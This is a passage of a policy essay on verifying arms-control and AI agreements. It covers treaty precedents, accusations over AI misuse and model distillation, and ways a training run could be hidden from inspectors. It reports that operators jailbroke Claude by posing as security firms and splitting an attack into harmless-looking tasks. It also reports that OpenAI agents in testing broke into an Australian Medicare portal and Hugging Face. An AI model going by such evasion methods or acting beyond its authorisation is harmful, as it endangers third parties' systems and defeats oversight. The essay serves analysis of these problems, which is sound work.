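Løvold concludes that states that want real rules must now look outside the CCW. The idea dates back to at least December 2021, when the previous review conference also failed, with Russia and the United States again opposed. Amnesty International UK compared that situation to the one that had led to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, and Fortune (2021) reported that some campaigners saw the failure as their best opportunity in years. But no negotiation outside the CCW began, and five years later campaigners were back in Geneva asking for the same thing.

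The two earlier treaties show that a majority of governments can agree on a ban quickly once they stop waiting for the rest. Canada invited governments to negotiate a landmine ban in October 1996, and they signed it in December 1997. Norway launched the cluster munitions talks in February 2007, and governments adopted the text in May 2008. China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty.

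Both treaties nevertheless affected countries outside them. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped because most potential buyers had promised not to own them. After Britain signed the cluster munitions convention, the United States agreed to remove its stocks of these weapons from British territory. Banks and pension funds in several countries refused to invest in the manufacturers. In 2016 Textron, the last American producer of cluster bombs, announced it would stop making them and blamed the difficulty of getting official approval for exports. Other causes included the outcry over Saudi Arabia's use of the bombs in Yemen.

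Most of this pressure came through customers, allies and investors, and some of it imposed material costs. It worked best on the United States, which has many allies in the treaties and companies that answer to shareholders. It worked much less well on Russia, which has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine and used cluster munitions there since the first days of the invasion. Even the United States did not always yield to it in an emergency, and began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. The landmine treaty has since lost members near Russia's border, and Swissinfo mentions this setback as one reason the Geneva talks mattered.

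China's record on the landmine ban is the most relevant here. For many years it has voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the ban and has sent observers to the treaty's meetings, but it has never joined the treaty. It would probably treat a ban on autonomous weapons the same way. Supporters of such a ban might still settle for that, because a state that praises a rule every year will find it harder to attack the rule openly when it wants an exception.

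A ban on autonomous weapons would start with some disadvantages compared with the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. France, Germany and Britain joined both of those treaties, so American forces had to take notice. According to the Guardian, several of the countries that now build AI weapons, including Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey, do not want a binding law. Without them, the treaty would include few of the United States' military partners and few important arms suppliers. Autonomous weapons are also harder to identify. Campaigners could photograph an unexploded cluster bomb and read the maker's markings, but a drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that does not.

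163 states have voted to negotiate, and the General Assembly could start talks by majority vote, the way it adopted the test ban. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* identifies the Assembly, and regional meetings in Latin America and Africa, as places to build political and moral pressure. If the Assembly did so, China could no longer rely on Russia's veto to block talks and would have to decide whether to attend. Staying away would mean refusing an invitation from the developing countries it says it represents.

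## Accusations over AI, and what could be proved under an AI agreement

There is no AI treaty to violate, but governments and companies have accused one another of using AI models for hacking, copying models and losing control of them. These disputes show what kinds of evidence accusers rely on and who holds it.

### Hacking with an American model

In November 2025 the American company Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

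Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities. But it named no victims, published no technical traces that other investigators could look for, and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement, and outsiders had little evidence to the contrary except Anthropic's word.

The accusation's effect on the group is hard to judge, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone criminals, now uses the group's method. Anthropic now describes the 2025 campaign more cautiously, as "suspected" state-sponsored. Its case against a Russian espionage group is easier to check, because it published technical indicators and noted that its findings fit earlier public reports on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's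 name for APT29.

### Copying American models

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and no law forbids the technique itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This time the company gave its evidence. It said it had used details of the requests to trace some to particular researchers at DeepSeek and to match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of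 its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*, Anthropic later told two senators that Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts.

The US government made the charge itself in April 2026. In a White House memo, Kratsios accused actors based mostly in China of large, deliberate copying campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Commentators at Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would frighten Chinese developers.

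American officials then protested privately to Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. That month Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry answered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

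On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that it listed the American models each company had allegedly copied and how the companies had disguised their requests. The agencies were much vaguer about the Chinese state. They claimed only that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a phrase that ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) also quotes, and not that the government had ordered it.

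The commerce ministry's reply, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), called distillation a normal practice, threatened countermeasures and offered talks. China was disputing whether distillation is wrong as much as what its firms had done. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that many of the facts were public. In one paper, researchers in Shanghai described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. An accuser can cite such papers without exposing a source, but they do not prove that anybody used fake accounts or copied on an industrial scale.

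The accusations have not visibly stopped the copying. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns. Comparing this total with the February one cannot show how fast the copying grew, because they cover different companies and periods, and detection may have improved. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that technical safeguards had more effect. They helped delay the next large model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and Moonshot began copying Google's and Meta's models when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

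In a small sign of caution, Chinese developers asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. They may have worried about their reputation, but Bessent had also threatened to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington had listed none of them over distillation by mid-October. China's response fits Terman's account of shaming between rivals.

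### An agent in an Australian health portal

On 18 June 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says the model reached non-public statistics but no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its tests after its agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

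OpenAI conceded quickly. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company would now report incidents before it fully understood them. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI had already told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The company also said it would support a legal duty to report.

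Embarrassment probably helped, but Australia could also regulate OpenAI and was examining whether it had broken the law. OpenAI could hardly deny the Medicare breach because the evidence came from its own records. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

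Australia blamed a company, and nobody suggested that Washington had ordered the intrusion. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing might well have suspected an American intelligence operation, and an email from OpenAI would have been weak evidence that it was an accident. Conversely, a government caught hacking could falsely blame a runaway agent.

### Companies as accusers and accused

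Anthropic and OpenAI both accuse Chinese developers, and both have had to admit that their own agents broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases, but here too the company was checking itself.

Their commercial interests give others another reason to doubt the accusations. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses, and it argues that their copying strengthens the case for the chip export controls it already supported. Anthropic is also open to mockery over its own conduct. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had collected for training, and Lichtenberg's (2026) headline for *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* included the joke "How the turn tables". Chow and Levin's experiments suggest that such retorts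 can work.

The accusations may still be true. An admission against a company's own interest, such as OpenAI's email to Australia, deserves more trust than a charge against a competitor. But a government that bases its accusations on company records is open to the same doubts as the companies. An AI agreement would need a way for a third party to examine those records.

### What would give away a breach

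Suppose China, Russia and the United States had agreed to report large training runs in advance, declare their big data centres and ban weapons that choose human targets without a person's approval.

**A concealed training run** would leave the least evidence. The data centre may be legal and already declared, so the accuser would have to show what its chips were used for. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in less than two months. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that cluster would draw about 3 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory. A run on 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts. Satellites could detect the site and perhaps its heat, but the operator could say the chips were being used to answer customers' questions.

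Developers can also split a training run across sites. The research group Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a run using 10 gigawatts, far more than any single site then supplied, could be spread over about two dozen linked sites. Epoch was looking for a way around electricity shortages, but a government could use the same technique to avoid building one conspicuous campus.

Researchers disagree about how small a training run an agreement must be able to catch, and about whether the tools exist. In a 2025 RAND paper, Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check projects that use thousands of advanced chips, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. But much of the technology was still unbuilt or untested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt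 work on superintelligence, proposed stricter rules that year. They would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. MIRI thinks its scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concedes that better training methods could weaken it.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach MIRI's limit, but 750 would take less than six weeks. An American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 starts at roughly 750 chips, so inspectors using its threshold could miss a run that MIRI would ban.

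Insiders may be the best source. People familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that its unreleased model had roughly 3 trillion parameters and was behind schedule, and explained what was delaying it. A military project would probably leak less. An accuser relying on an insider could seldom publish enough to convince Indonesia or Brazil without endangering that person. It would also be hard to tie the run to a state if a private company carried it out, unless the agreement made each government answerable for every company on its territory.

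**An undeclared data centre** is easier to expose, at least if it is large. Substations, cooling equipment and construction work show up in commercial satellite images, from which Epoch estimates how much power known sites can use. Anybody can buy these images, so publishing them reveals no secret method. But the images cannot show what is inside. A building with a big power supply and rows of fans could hold AI chips, ordinary servers or machines for mining cryptocurrency.

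Chip records would help narrow this down, but they have large gaps. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate was 140,000 chips, which would need nearly 200 megawatts by the figures above. American sales records also don't cover Huawei's chips, which Z.AI and DeepSeek are learning to use, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

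A site's location usually determines which government should have declared it, but doesn't always show who benefits from it. Moonshot reportedly planned to spend $150 million on access to Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre before it dropped the deal. If such a site went undeclared, an agreement would have to specify whether Indonesia, China or both had broken the rule.

**A banned use of autonomous weapons** leaves plenty of physical evidence, such as bodies, craters, video and debris. Investigators can often work out which side fired, especially when the two armies use different equipment. But the wreckage doesn't show whether a person approved the target, which is the decisive fact. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published a breakdown of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and select targets by itself. The drone contained an American Nvidia computing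 module. The module shows what the drone was capable of, but not whether it selected its own target on a particular flight.

A missing radio signal is also inconclusive, because the operator may have used a fibre-optic cable or chosen the target before launch. A captured drone with its software and flight records intact would be much better evidence. But the army that captured it might not want to publish the analysis, since the enemy would learn which weaknesses to repair. The accused state holds the clearest proof of innocence, its own log of human approvals, but would be reluctant to release it because the log would show an enemy how the state picks targets.

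### Which term matters most

The inequality introduced earlier can show where reputational pressure on a concealed training run is weakest. This example assumes a 40 percent chance that others detect the run (d = 0.4), a 30 percent chance that they believe the charge (q = 0.3), and a reputational loss of 8 if they do (R = 8). It leaves out sanctions and any gain from defiance. The numbers are invented, but a low q seems reasonable because no other government confirmed the American charge about the June 2020 seismic signal.

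| Assumption changed | d | q | R | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Others are certain to detect the run | 1.0 | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Others are certain to believe the charge | 0.4 | 1.0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Reputation is worth twice as much | 0.4 | 0.3 | 16 | 1.9 |
| Detection and belief both improve | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8 | 3.8 |

Because the terms multiply, raising any of them by 10 percent has the same effect. Belief is the limiting term here because it has the most room to rise. For an undeclared data centre, public satellite images might make q high and leave detection as the limiting term, particularly for small sites.

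As in the earlier example, reputation alone could not prevent a run worth 10 to the state. The agreement would need to add material penalties of about 13 with the improved figures in the last row, or about 75 with the original figures. No government is likely to accept a penalty of 75 in advance. Better proof therefore also greatly reduces the penalties needed for deterrence. The formula overstates this effect somewhat, because sanctions do not always depend on whether others believe the accusation.

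### How to make the accusation

Negotiators could choose among four procedures, or combine them.

**Open accusation** is the fastest option and does not need the accused state's cooperation. It can warn other victims, as the September advisory did by describing how the copiers disguised their requests. It also prevents the accuser from quietly trading the complaint for a tariff concession. But both governments commit themselves before anyone neutral has looked at the evidence. The accused will probably deny everything, and an accuser that turns out to be wrong loses credibility for the next case. Publicity may also convince other states that cheating is common, as Carnegie and Carson warn.

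False accusations could be common, because most sites will be honest. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 sites, two of which are cheating, with a test that catches 80 percent of cheats but also flags 5 percent of honest sites. The test would flag about 1.6 cheating sites and 9.9 honest ones, so accusations based on it alone would be wrong about six times in seven. If inspectors added a second test that was equally accurate and made its errors independently, accusations against sites that failed both would still be wrong about 28 percent of the time.

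Notifying a state confidentially before accusing it publicly gives it time to explain an innocent cause, or to correct a real breach without publicly backing down. This is especially useful for accidents, since nobody wants a runaway agent to start a crisis. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing could carry such notices, though Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

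Private notice also gives a guilty state time to remove evidence, as happened before the Biopreparat visits, and a company can delete training records much faster than a laboratory can remove equipment. The accused may also listen politely and change nothing, as happened in the Chengdu talks, although these were not a pure test of private diplomacy because the White House had already made its accusation public in April. A short deadline and a duty to preserve records from the moment of notice would reduce both problems, although a state willing to cheat may also destroy its records.

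**A neutral technical body** would directly affect whether others believe an accusation, which is the weakest term in the example. Morse and Pratt's experiments suggest that an expert reply can undo the effect of a denial, and a non-aligned government could accept the body's findings without siding with Washington or Beijing. The body could also protect sources by examining secret evidence and publishing only its conclusion, but this would work only if others trusted the inspectors.

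Earning that trust could take years, because many people with the right skills work or have worked for the companies under inspection, and each government would suspect the other's experts of stealing model designs. A body without access can also do harm. If it reports that the evidence is inconclusive, as the test ban organisation did over the 2020 signal, a guilty state will present this as an acquittal. If an investigation needs the consensus of the body's members, an accused member can block it.

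The effect of **penalties fixed in advance** does not depend on whether a government cares about its image, so they are attractive against a state that expects a bad reputation anyway. They also remove the bargaining over how to respond to a breach, and may deter better because a state knows the penalty before it cheats. For AI, the obvious penalty is losing access to chips and foreign data centres. Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

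Automatic penalties also make a false finding much more damaging, so an accused state will fight harder over the facts and have less reason to confess. OpenAI might have made its admission to Australia later, or never, if doing so had triggered an automatic ban. Penalties can also hurt bystanders. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whose support an accuser would want. No great power is likely to sign an agreement that lets others punish it automatically on disputed evidence.

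A workable agreement would probably require the accuser to begin with a confidential notice, with a reply due within days. Unresolved cases would then go to the technical body, whose findings would be published. The accuser could still speak publicly if people were in immediate danger. Automatic penalties would fit best where the facts are beyond dispute, such as when a state turns inspectors away or misses the deadline to hand over its records. A state wrongly suspected of a secret training run could then avoid punishment by opening the site to inspectors, though it might still refuse in order to protect unrelated military secrets.
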